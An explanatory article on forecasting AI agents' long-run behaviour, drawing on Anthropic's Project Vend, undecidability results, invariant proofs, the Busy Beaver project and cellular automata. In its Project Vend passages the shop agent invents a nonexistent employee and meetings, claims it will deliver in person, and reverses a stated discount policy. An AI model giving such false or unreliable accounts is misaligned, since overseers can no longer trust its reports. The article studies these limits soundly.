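# Predicting an AI agent's long-run behaviour from how it computes each step

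## What does it mean to know an agent's steps and to predict its run?

An AI agent is an AI model, today usually a large language model, that works in a loop: it receives input, acts, receives the result, and acts again. One pass through the loop is a step. A run is the whole sequence of steps from start to stop, including everything the agent and its surroundings did. Fixing a typo in a file may take three steps, and managing a business for a month may take many thousands.

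The same computation produces every one of those steps, so one way to forecast an agent might be to study that computation closely and work out where it leads. Researchers disagree about how well this can work, and some doubt that forecasting an agent requires understanding it at all. They disagree partly because "knowing what the agent does at each step" can mean at least four things, and so can "predicting what it will do". A claim that is true for one pair of meanings can be false for another.

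The question has become practical because people now leave agents to do substantial work alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's coding agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026) repeats OpenAI's caveat that some of that rise may come from researchers delegating different tasks. The task lengths are also the time a person would need, and an agent's running time can be far shorter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, and that in early January only one stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes.

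But an agent can take many actions in 45 minutes, and people do not check them all. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code act without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience, who also interrupted it more often. Anyone who stops approving each action is relying on a forecast of what the agent will do, even if they have never stated it.

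### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder, and the user's request. The model then produces text that is either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a request to use a tool, such as a command that prints the README. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the request and the tool's output to the prompt, and sends the whole longer prompt back to the model.

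The model retains nothing between queries. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same throughout the run, so any information about the run has to come from its input, called the context. The context grows with every step and has a maximum length, called the context window. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in answer to one request and exhaust the window. Codex therefore replaces the history with something much shorter once the history passes a set length. Early versions used a written summary, while in the current version the replacement also includes an encrypted item that the user cannot read. Other agents keep notes in files and look them up later. With either method, a detail that drops out of the context has no further effect on the agent unless the agent encounters it again.

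One line of notation covers all of this:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), e(t))

x(t) is everything the agent carries into step t, which is the context and any stored notes. e(t) is what the agent receives from outside during that step, such as the contents of a file, a search result or a message from a customer. F is the rule that turns x(t) and e(t) into the agent's next state. F depends on the harness, its tools and its method of shortening the history as well as on the model's weights, so an engineer who rewrites the shortening procedure changes F without changing the network. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software usually picks among them at random. If these random draws are counted as part of e(t), F gives exactly one next state for each x(t) and e(t).

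Applying the rule twice gives x(2) = F(F(x(0), e(0)), e(1)). Computing x(1000) the same way requires all thousand inputs from e(0) to e(999), none of which can be worked out from F alone. Someone who knows F perfectly knows how the agent would reply to any customer message in any given state. Forecasting what the agent will actually do also requires knowledge of the customers, suppliers and websites it deals with, some of which will react to what it did earlier.

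The same gap appears in research on world models, which are learned models of how an environment responds to actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, distinguishes a "predictor", which gives the environment's next state, from a "simulator", which chains such predictions over many steps without breaking the environment's laws. It treats chaining as a further capability that a good one-step predictor may lack. This distinction applies to e, since the paper is about the model an agent uses to anticipate its surroundings. A person forecasting the agent needs a similar capability for e and F together.

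### Four kinds of knowledge

Suppose an agent runs a small online shop for a month, answering customers, setting prices, ordering stock and keeping notes on its cash balance. This example is invented, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a similar real experiment. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent could search the web, send emails, chat with customers and change prices. It also needed a notes tool because the shop's full history would have overflowed its context window.

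Someone might, to begin with, have the agent's weights. A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the previous layer's results. The intermediate numbers are called activations. With the weights and enough computing power, anyone can calculate every activation and output exactly, for any input, and can change any activation to see what effect it has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this situation is odd for a science, because the measurements are exact and the experiments repeat perfectly, yet understanding is still missing. They use the three levels at which the vision scientist David Marr analysed information processing: what a system computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and how physical machinery carries the algorithm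 out. Knowing the weights answers nearly every question about the machinery but leaves the other two levels open.

On 31 March 2025, for example, the agent in Project Vend began referring to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. By the next morning it was promising to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The episode ended after the agent noticed that it was April Fool's Day and wrote in its notes about a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. Although Anthropic made the model and has its weights, it reported that it did not know what had triggered the episode.

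A mechanistic explanation is an account of how a network's parts produce its output. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the search for one to the way biologists work, breaking a system into components, finding out what each contributes, and working out how they act together. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. Researchers who examined the network found high-level neurons sensitive both to images and to written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook conclude that testing needs to be supplemented with this kind of analysis, because nobody can test every input that a deployed system might meet. This is a good argument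 about single steps, but CLIP receives one image and gives one answer, so the example leaves open how useful an explanation is once the output has been fed back into the input a few thousand times.

The probe is a more modest tool for looking inside. It is a small model that researchers train to read one chosen piece of information from the activations, such as whether the shop agent is dealing with an angry customer. A successful probe shows that the activations contain that information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, drawing on the philosopher Harding, count this as only one of three conditions for saying that the activations represent something, so a working probe falls well short of an explanation.

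Local functional knowledge is knowing what the agent does at one step, given its state and input, whether or not one knows how it does it. A shop employee who had read ten thousand of the agent's replies might know that it gives way on price when a customer asks twice, without knowing what an activation is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an account of a network behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate stages also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Local functional knowledge requires only that the outputs match. It can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Somebody who had watched CLIP sort thousands of unlabelled apples would have had excellent local functional knowledge of how it handles them, but that knowledge would have failed when an apple had a paper label on it.

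Knowing an agent's goal can also make it possible to predict its behaviour without knowing its steps. A person who knows that a thermostat is set to 20 degrees can forecast the temperature at midnight without knowing when the boiler will fire. The shop agent's instructions told it to generate profits, but when a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it answered that it would keep the request in mind. It also quoted prices for tungsten cubes, which had become a craze among the staff, without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss. Anthropic later suspected that training the model to be helpful had led it to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, a forecaster who assumed that the agent's goal was the one in its instructions would have been wrong. Even knowing the right goal helps a forecaster only to the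 extent that the agent is competent enough to reach it.

### Four kinds of forecast

Forecasts of the shop's month differ just as much in what they claim.

| Kind of forecast | Example for the shop | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sequence of actions | On day 9 the agent orders 24 cans of cola, raises the price of oranges to $2.95, then answers a complaint | Any different action |
| Frequency or average | It grants a discount in about one in five conversations where a customer asks for one | A clearly different rate over many conversations |
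| Guarantee | It never sends money to an account outside an approved list | One such payment |
| Final outcome | The shop ends the month with more money than it had at the start | The closing balance |

They also require different knowledge of e. Predicting the exact sequence requires knowing every message, price and random draw that the world will supply, in order, which isn't feasible for a real shop even if F is known perfectly. Predicting an average requires only the rates at which various situations come up. A guarantee requires no prediction of e, but the agent must never reach a forbidden state or take a forbidden action under any sequence e(0), e(1), e(2) and so on that could occur, including those a determined fraudster would choose. A thousand consecutive months without a violation are encouraging but don't establish this.

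It is harder to say how predictable final outcomes are. Many different sequences of sales lead to similar final balances, so a forecaster can sometimes predict the balance without predicting the sequence. But a few large events can also decide the balance. In Project Vend, the steepest fall in the shop's value came from one big purchase of metal cubes, which the agent then priced below cost. A forecaster could have estimated the rate of discounts perfectly and still been very wrong about the closing balance.

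The agent's average behaviour was also hard to predict. An employee questioned giving Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up nearly all of the shop's customers. The agent agreed and, after more discussion, announced that it would drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anyone who had relied on that announcement to forecast the next week would have been wrong, even though the agent could not have stated its intention more clearly.

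Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on the experiment's second phase, describes a much more successful business. Newer models ran the shop, the agent could always see what it had paid for its stock, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks at a loss became rare. Anthropic considered the required checks one of the most effective changes, but also observed that its employees had grown tired of pressing the agent for deals. Both F and e, as defined above, had therefore changed, and the improved balance alone does not show how much each contributed. Anthropic still said it was very hard to predict how agents will perform in the real world, and that simulations are of limited help.

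By then a forecast of profit would have come true in most weeks, but no one could have guaranteed that the agent would never agree to an unlawful contract. An engineer proposed that the shop lock in a price for January's onions. The agent and a second agent that Anthropic had installed to manage it were ready to go ahead until another member of staff mentioned that a 1958 American law forbids trading in onion futures.

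## If the rule for each step is known exactly, can the long run be worked out?

A computer program is the clearest case of a system whose steps someone knows exactly. Its text fixes what happens next in every situation, so an analyst who has the text knows all of F without having to decipher a network. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is known as the halting problem.

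Suppose a programmer claims to have written such a procedure, H. Someone else can then build H into a new program, D. D receives the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H returns "stops", and stops if H returns "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's answer is about D itself, and D does the opposite of what H returns. H is therefore wrong about D, and the same construction produces a counterexample to any replacement for H.

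In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result from stopping to every non-trivial question about what a program does, where "non-trivial" means that the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. One such question is whether an agent will ever send money to a stranger. For any program P, one can write a shop agent that responds to its first message by running P to the end and then wiring money to a stranger. This agent sends the money if and only if P stops. A checker that could answer the question for every possible agent could therefore also determine whether P stops, and Turing had shown that no checker can do that for every P.

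### What the theorems leave open

Researchers have carried these theorems over to AI almost unchanged. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) ask whether a verifier could establish that every output of any given model would pass a judge function, which takes the model's input and output and returns true or false. Their counterexample, which works like D, is a model that contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on the model's own code, and produces a bad output if the verifier approves. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) makes a similar argument about certifying that a system has artificial general intelligence, including the case where the system tries to certify itself.

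In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) cites Rice's theorem in arguing that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", although he accepts that people can still make statistical predictions and foresee a system's broad behaviour. His proof is a separate argument that a person who could predict every decision of a system smarter than any person would have to be as smart as the system. Even if that is right, it only rules out predicting every decision. People can still correctly predict, for example, that a program with no network connection will never send an email, however clever it is.

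The theorems rule out any single method that gives the right answer for all programs, but they don't show that any particular agent is unpredictable. H fails on D only because D's author was free to build D around H. It is easy to prove that a program which prints "hello" and then ends will stop. Melo and colleagues make the same point when they say the key word in their result is "arbitrary". They recommend building AI systems out of parts that engineers have already proved safe, joined in ways that keep them safe, instead of trying to verify a finished system.

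The theorems also don't rule out a checker that sometimes returns "unknown". Majumdar's result, for instance, is about certification that is both sound (it never approves a system that lacks the property) and complete (it never rejects a system that has it). A shop owner can do without completeness, because rejecting some safe agents costs money but doesn't give an unsafe one access to the till.

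Real computers also differ from Turing's in having limited memory. A machine with finitely many possible states and no outside input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself. If the machine does take outside input, an analyst can in principle list every state that some sequence of inputs could lead to and check whether any is forbidden. So an algorithm can answer every question of this kind about a fixed, finite agent.

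Even when an answer exists, finding it may take too much computation. If a model can distinguish 100,000 tokens and its context window holds 200,000 of them, the number of possible full contexts is 100,000 to the power of 200,000, which is a one followed by a million zeros. Melo and colleagues suggest that engineers aim for something like 2^80 possibilities, which is about a one followed by 24 zeros and already a very large search. In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives the example of chess, which has only about 10^44 positions. A correct move therefore exists for each one, but no computer could work through them all. He also shows that finiteness helps only when the system is fixed, because certifying a safety property across all possible finite hardware configurations is undecidable.

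Putting a model in a loop brings back some of the difficulty. A single call to a language model always ends, because each token takes a fixed amount of arithmetic and the software caps the number of tokens. Melo and colleagues point out that an agent built from these calls isn't guaranteed to stop, and that a judge which inspects one output at a time was never designed to assess the whole run. They propose forcing the agent to stop, for example with a counter that ends the run after a set number of steps. They claim that this also makes the agent's other properties decidable, but this is true only if the inputs are limited too. For example, an agent might receive a number n, run a program P for n steps, and pay a stranger if P has stopped by then. Every run of this agent ends, but whether it is safe for every n still depends on whether P ever stops.

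Gumbau Mezquita's more distinctive claim is about systems that rewrite their own code. He represents self-modification as a rule that maps the program a system is running to the one it will run next. For a wide class of such rules, he proves that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the rewrite will change its safety status. The proof uses Rice's theorem a second time, because whether a program keeps its safety status through a rewrite is also a property of what the program does. He concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing what it computes.

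That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem as Gumbau Mezquita states it. The theorem covers programs whose present safety may be unknown, but the conclusion is about a program already certified as safe. In his own example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rewriting rule removes all of its answers except the one for input 0. It is therefore easy to predict that a program known to be safe now will be unsafe after the rewrite. For some other rules, the question stays undecidable even for programs known to be safe, so a weaker version of the claim survives, but it is still about a method that has to work for every program. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that the theorem may no longer apply if engineers restrict the system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, which would somewhat limit its ability to improve itself. They could then verify in advance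 that each kind of change always turns a safe program into another safe one.

### Proofs about runs of any length

Program analysts usually prove things about long runs by checking each kind of step once, instead of following every sequence of steps. They look for an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. An invariant holds after one step, therefore after two, and so on for as long as the run lasts.

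Suppose the shop agent can spend money only through a payment tool, and the tool rejects any payment larger than the current balance. The shop opens with $1,000, and no step can take the balance below zero. A sale adds money, a rejected payment changes nothing, and an accepted payment is at most the current balance, so it leaves zero or more. The balance therefore never goes negative, however long the agent runs.

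The proof holds for any model, because it allows for the model requesting any payment at any time, whether for good reasons or because a fraudster has tricked it. But it depends on knowing every way the balance can change. If the bank can deduct a monthly fee without going through the tool, the proof fails. It also fails if the tool can handle two requests at once, since two payments of $80 might each pass the check against a balance of $100 before either is deducted.

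The same method can't prove the rule "never email a customer twice" if the state contains only the balance. An agent's request to email a customer might be the first in one run and the second in another, and if the balance is the same in both, the tool can't distinguish them. A check on the present step can help only if the state also includes a record of past emails.

The email tool could therefore keep a list of addresses, refuse to send to any address on it, and add each new address at the moment it sends the email. The property to prove is then that nobody has received two emails and that everyone who has received one is on the list. The proof needs the second part because otherwise the tool might send to someone whose earlier email wasn't recorded. The list also has to be stored where the agent can't lose it. If it were only in the context, the shortening of the history described earlier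 could delete an address, and the customer would get a second email. The proof also doesn't cover a customer with two addresses, unless the tool can recognise that both belong to the same person.

Invariants show that something bad never happens. To show that something eventually happens, such as a run ending, analysts use a ranking function, which is a whole number calculated from the state that never goes below zero and gets smaller at every step. Such a number can't fall forever, so the run must end. Melo and colleagues' step counter is the simplest kind. An agent with 500 steps left has 499 after the next one. A ranking function can also be based on the work itself. Suppose the agent has 40 complaints to deal with, no new ones can arrive, and at each step it must either close a complaint or send one of at most three emails about it. Each complaint takes at most four steps, so the whole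 job takes at most 160. If customers can send new complaints while the agent works, this argument fails. The step counter still guarantees that the agent stops, but the agent may leave some complaints open.

People can find invariants for small programs by thinking about them. For large ones they need software, and much of that software relies on abstract interpretation, which means running a program on rough descriptions of its values instead of the values themselves. Take this program:

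x = 0; while x is below 100, add 3 to x

An interval analysis records only the lowest and highest values x might have. The range starts as 0 to 0. After one pass x might be 0 or 3, so the range becomes 0 to 3, and after two passes it becomes 0 to 6. To avoid following every pass, the analysis sets the upper limit to infinity and then uses the loop's test to lower it. Only values up to 99 can enter another pass, and adding 3 gives at most 102, so x always lies between 0 and 102. The loop ends only when x is at least 100, so the analysis gives an exit value between 100 and 102.

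The analysis couldn't narrow the result to the true value, 102, because an interval doesn't record that x is always a multiple of 3. If the software also tracks the remainder when x is divided by 3, only 102 is left. (The same loop has an easy ranking function, the number of passes still to come, which starts at 34 and falls by one each time.) An abstract interpretation can be vague in this way, but if the software is correct, it never leaves out a value that could occur. Someone who asked the interval analysis whether the program can end with x equal to 101 would get "possibly", but would get a definite no for 200.

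### Five states and six

A project to settle an old problem about tiny programs called Turing machines gives an unusually complete picture of what such methods can work out. Each machine has a tape of cells that contain 0 or 1, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a table. For each internal state and symbol, the table gives what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A five-state machine's table has only ten entries. The problem was to find the fifth Busy Beaver value, S(5), which is the largest number of steps that any five-state machine takes before stopping when it starts on a tape of zeros.

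In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this is the maximum meant showing that every other five-state machine either stops no later or never stops. In 1990 the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration, made up largely of people without academic posts, proved it in 2024. There are about 16.7 trillion possible rule tables for a five-state machine. The collaboration reduced these to 181,385,789 by leaving out machines that differ from one already included only in their labels or in entries they never use.

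The collaboration then wrote programs called deciders. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) defines a decider as a program that takes a machine and returns "halt", "nonhalt" or "unknown". Each decider recognises some kinds of behaviour and returns "unknown" for the rest, which let the collaboration make progress even though no single method works for every machine.

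| Method | How it settles a machine | Machines settled |
|---|---|---|
| Loop detection | Finds that the machine stops early, or repeats a pattern in place or further along the tape | 175,373,810 |
| Short strings | Finds an invariant expressed in the short strings of symbols that can occur on the tape | 6,005,142 |
| Repeated blocks | Finds an invariant expressed in repeating blocks of symbols | 6,577 |
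| Finite automata | Checks a proof expressed as a simple string-recognising machine | 23 |
| Weighted automata | Checks a similar proof that can also keep count | 17 |
| Long simulation | Runs the machine until it stops | 183 |
| Conversion | Reduces the machine to one with an existing proof | 24 |
| Individual proofs | People work out a proof for that machine | 13 |

Apart from the proofs for loops, nearly all the proofs that a machine runs forever use the same kind of invariant as the shop's balance. The analyst or the software finds a set of situations that includes the starting position, that no step can leave, and in which the machine never stops. Some methods apply more widely than others. Loop detection alone settled about 97% of the machines, but for the 6,577 in the third row the collaboration had to search for suitable settings machine by machine, and finding some of the finite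 automata took weeks of computing.

To settle the last 13 machines, people had to understand what the machines were doing. Five of them run two binary counters, one at each end of the tape. When a counter overflows, the machine resets it, and the machine would stop if another overflow came during the reset. The proofs use an invariant that rules this out, and someone had to recognise the counters before they could state it. In the terms used earlier for neural networks, people had fully known the machinery for years, since it is only a ten-entry table, but they also needed the algorithm. Georgi Georgiev had already picked out all 13 machines in 2003. His program failed to settle some of them, and he marked the others for proof by hand.

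The Turing machine known as Skelet #1 behaves chaotically for more than 5.4 × 10^51 steps, then repeats one pattern forever as it moves along the tape, with each repetition taking about 8.5 billion steps. No one could have discovered this by running the machine one step at a time. Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki used a simulator that can skip over long stretches, and it reached the later state with far less work than carrying out every step would take, so the early chaos wasn't computationally irreducible. Another machine, Skelet #17, was the last to be solved, and its formal proof runs to almost 7,000 lines. The finished proof of S(5) is a program written in Coq, a system that checks every logical step, and a laptop can check the whole proof in about 45 minutes.

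Nobody knows how to determine whether some six-state machines ever stop. Blanchard and colleagues count about 33 billion six-state machines after removing duplicates, of which about 1,214 remained undecided when they wrote, even after roughly 2,000 individual proofs. The best known of these is Antihydra. Analysts understand it completely in one sense, because they have translated its table into simple arithmetic. The sequence starts at 8. An even number n is followed by 3n/2, and an odd number n by (3n − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. The machine stops if, at any point, the sequence has included more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

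This resembles the Collatz problem, in which one repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Every starting number anyone has tried eventually leads to 1, but nobody has proved that all of them do. In Antihydra's sequence, odd and even numbers seem to turn up at random, about equally often. If they really were random, the chance of the machine ever stopping would be about 5 × 10^−224,394,395. But the sequence is deterministic, so this estimate does not prove that the machine runs forever. Blanchard and colleagues report that, under bad models of this sort, machines that provably never stop have had a 100% chance of stopping. For another unsolved six-state machine, the same kind of reasoning gives only a 3/5 chance that it runs forever.

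Although the theorems allow proofs about particular programs, the usual axioms of mathematics can fail to settle whether a program with a known table ever stops. People have built a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, one of the standard systems of axioms, and stops if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel nobody can prove this within ZF. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). They are consciously imitating earlier predictions, including Brady's, which turned out to be wrong.

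### Neural networks that control machines

Engineers use methods closely related to invariants and ranking functions to prove that a neural network will keep a physical machine under control. The machine runs in a loop much like an agent's, in which sensors measure the state, the network computes a command for the motors, and physics determines the next state. A Lyapunov function is a number calculated from the state that is zero at the target and, like a ranking function, falls at every step elsewhere. A barrier certificate is an invariant that defines a safe region that no step leaves.

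A made-up device is simple enough to check by hand. Its state is one number, x, its signed distance from a target. Without correction, x grows by 20% at each step. A network with two artificial neurons controls a motor that pushes the device back towards the target. When x is between −1 and 1, the push is −x. Further out, the push is 1 unit towards the target, which is the motor's maximum. The next value of x is therefore 0.2x when x is between −1 and 1, 1.2x − 1 when x is above 1, and 1.2x + 1 when x is below −1.

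The distance from the target, x, can serve as the Lyapunov function. Near the target, each step cuts x to a fifth of its value. Further out, each step changes x to 1.2x − 1, which is smaller than x whenever x is below 5. This shows, without simulation, that the device approaches the target from any starting point less than 5 away. With the same network and step rule, a device that starts at a distance of 4 moves to 3.8, then 3.56, and is within 0.15 of the target after nine steps, while one that starts at 6 moves to 6.2, then 6.44, and never comes back.

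Now add gusts of wind that can move the device by up to 0.1 in either direction at each step. A distance of 4.5 works as a barrier, because the worst possible step from there leads to 1.2 × 4.5 − 1 + 0.1 = 4.5. The device therefore stays within 4.5 for every sequence of gusts up to 0.1. With steady outward gusts of 0.2, the same device goes from 4.5 to 4.6, then to 4.72, and keeps moving further out. The proof depends on the limit on gusts, which somebody has to supply.

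Practical controllers have far more neurons, so engineers leave the cases to software. The software can divide the possible states into small regions and calculate bounds on the network's output over each, as the interval analysis did for x. The number of regions can grow very quickly with the number of state variables, and these proofs have mostly covered small systems. A pendulum that a motor balances upright has two state variables, its angle and its speed of rotation, and a drone with four rotors has about twelve. The proofs also assume equations for the machine's motion, limits on disturbances and measurement errors, and a starting state inside a stated region.

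A language-model agent provides almost none of this. Its state is a long text, and nobody has a way to measure distance between texts such that every step brings the agent closer to doing its job. Adding "not" to a note barely changes the text but may reverse what the agent does next. There are no equations for the customers who write to it, and no accepted limit on how strange or cunning their messages can be, like the limit of 0.1 on the wind. The network is also far larger than those in the control proofs. An analyst can still prove things about the tools, as with the balance and the emails, by assuming the model could do anything.

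That approach works only for properties that someone can write as a check on the state. For the onion contract from Project Vend, a tool could refuse every contract that a person hasn't approved. It would then be easy to prove that the agent never signs an unlawful contract on its own, but the tool would also stop it from signing lawful ones on its own. Letting those through automatically would require a test that separates lawful contracts from unlawful ones, and a proof about the tool would be only as reliable as that test.

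## Must a system be run to find out where it ends up?

Even when an algorithm can answer a question about a long run, it may have to do as much work as the run itself. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its later state with substantially less work than carrying out its steps. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, treats physical processes as computations. He notes that simulating every step always gives the result, and asks when a quicker method works. A quicker method works for an idealised planet, because a formula gives its position a million years from now as easily as its position tomorrow.

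Irreducibility is a different obstacle from chaos. In a chaotic system, forecasts fail because nobody knows the starting conditions exactly. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram argues that even someone with complete information about an irreducible system would have to go through almost as many steps as the system does. MathWorld's *Computational Irreducibility* explains that a faster computer finishes the computation sooner but doesn't provide a shortcut. If AI agents are irreducible, someone who knows an agent's rule F and all its inputs can reproduce its run but can't skip to the end.

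### Two rules for a row of cells

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. All the cells update at once, and a cell's next value depends only on its own present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight different patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules, numbered from 0 to 255. These are two of them in full:

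| Left, centre and right cell now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre cell next, Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Centre cell next, Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The tables differ in only three entries, and anyone can learn either of them in a minute. But the long runs are very different.

Under Rule 90, a cell's next value is the XOR of its two neighbours, which means that it is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Call the starting values a(x), where x is the position in the row. After one step, the cell at x holds a(x−1) XOR a(x+1). After two steps, it holds the XOR of what its neighbours held after one:

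(a(x−2) XOR a(x)) XOR (a(x) XOR a(x+2)) = a(x−2) XOR a(x+2)

The middle value a(x) appears twice and cancels, because anything XORed with itself is 0. Two steps of Rule 90 are therefore the same as one step with neighbours two places away. The same cancellation turns two of these double steps into one step with neighbours four places away, and so on. After 2^k steps, each cell is the XOR of the starting values of the two cells 2^k places to either side.

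A cell's value after 1,024 steps is therefore the XOR of two starting cells. Simulation takes 1,048,576 cell updates, because the answer depends on three cells one step earlier, five cells two steps earlier, and so on back to the start. Other numbers of steps are nearly as easy. Since 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six jumps are enough, and the answer is the XOR of 64 starting cells.

According to Moore (2018), in *Quasi-Linear Cellular Automata*, simulating t steps of a cellular automaton takes about t² sequential operations, or t rounds on a parallel computer that updates many cells at once. For rules like Rule 90, these fall to about t operations, or about log t parallel rounds. Rules without such a cancellation can have shortcuts too. Moore and Pnin (2018), in *Predicting Non-linear Cellular Automata Quickly by Decomposing Them into Linear Ones*, found fast methods for a wide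 variety of them, and a way to predict how defects in the patterns of Rule 18 wander and annihilate in pairs. Wolfram acknowledges in his book that one class of systems looks complicated but is reducible, though he "strongly" suspects that such systems are very rare. He may be right, but looking complicated is weak evidence of irreducibility, since Skelet #1, the Turing machine with the very long chaotic phase, turned out to have a shortcut.

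The evidence that a system must be run is stronger for Rule 110. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are 1. Nothing cancels the way it does in Rule 90. The row settles into a regular background with small patterns moving across it, and when these patterns collide they can change or produce others. Matthew Cook proved that, with the right starting row, these collisions can carry out any computation a computer can perform. This makes Rule 110 universal, so some questions about what it does over unlimited time are undecidable, for the same reasons as with Turing machines.

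But universality doesn't show that a fixed number of steps is hard to predict. Cook's construction translated programs into Rule 110 so inefficiently that a program that runs for 50 steps might need something like 2^50 steps of Rule 110. A shortcut through those steps might only have skipped the extra ones that the translation added. Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, describe how they ruled out this possibility with a much more efficient translation. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) reports that, with this translation, a program that runs for t steps needs at most about t³ log t steps of Rule 110.

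### What P-completeness shows

The efficient translation let Neary and Woods prove that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of operations that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Predicting whether a given cell will be 1 after t steps is in P, because simulation takes about t² operations. (By convention, the input includes t written as a string of t marks, so its length is at least t.) NC is the class of problems that a parallel computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input's length, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a power of the length itself. Predicting Rule 90 is in NC. For a million steps, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20, so an NC method might take a few hundred rounds instead of a million.

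A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, so a very fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P, and P and NC would be the same class. Most computer scientists believe they aren't. Neary and Woods therefore conclude that nobody can hope to predict Rule 110 that fast, even with a huge number of processors.

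This is strong evidence that Rule 110 has no shortcut like Rule 90's, but it doesn't prove irreducibility as Wolfram defines it. Nobody has proved that P and NC differ. The result also concerns the hardest starting rows, and some rows are trivial, such as a row of zeros, which never changes. P-completeness also allows smaller savings. For any of the 256 rules, one can build a table that gives the middle ten cells of every possible row of 30 after ten steps. The table has about a billion entries but only has to be built once, and each lookup then advances ten cells by ten steps. Wolfram calls such savings "superficial reducibility". Nobody has defined the boundary between superficial and real reducibility precisely, and P-completeness wouldn't exclude a method that cut a million parallel rounds to a thousand.

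P-completeness is also about the exact value of a particular cell, and people who forecast complicated systems seldom want anything so precise.

### Coarser questions

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld test whether complicated automata become predictable when described in less detail. They divide an automaton's row of cells into blocks of N, replace each block with a single coarse cell using some fixed summary, and look for a rule that runs on the coarse cells alone. For any starting row, running the original automaton for N steps and then summarising must give exactly the same result as summarising first and then running the coarse rule for one step. The attempt fails if two rows have the same summary but lead to different summaries later.

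Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which 1 is a car, 0 is empty road, and a car moves right if the space ahead is free. It has a coarse version that uses only the number of cars in each pair of cells. This coarse rule tracks the jams, the free-flowing traffic and the empty stretches, but not exactly where the cars are.

Rule 146 is a more surprising case, because its patterns look random. A cell becomes 1 only if the pattern around it is 001, 100 or 111. Suppose we group the cells in threes and let a coarse cell be 1 only if all three are 1. The coarse cells, updated once every three steps, then follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. This works because under Rule 146 an unbroken run of 1s loses a cell from each end at every step, and three 1s in a row can only come from five in a row the step before. A group of three can therefore be all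 1s after three steps only if it and both neighbouring groups were all 1s at the start. If the longest run of 1s is 101 cells, we can immediately tell that no run will be longer than three after 49 steps, although the rest of the row may be disordered.

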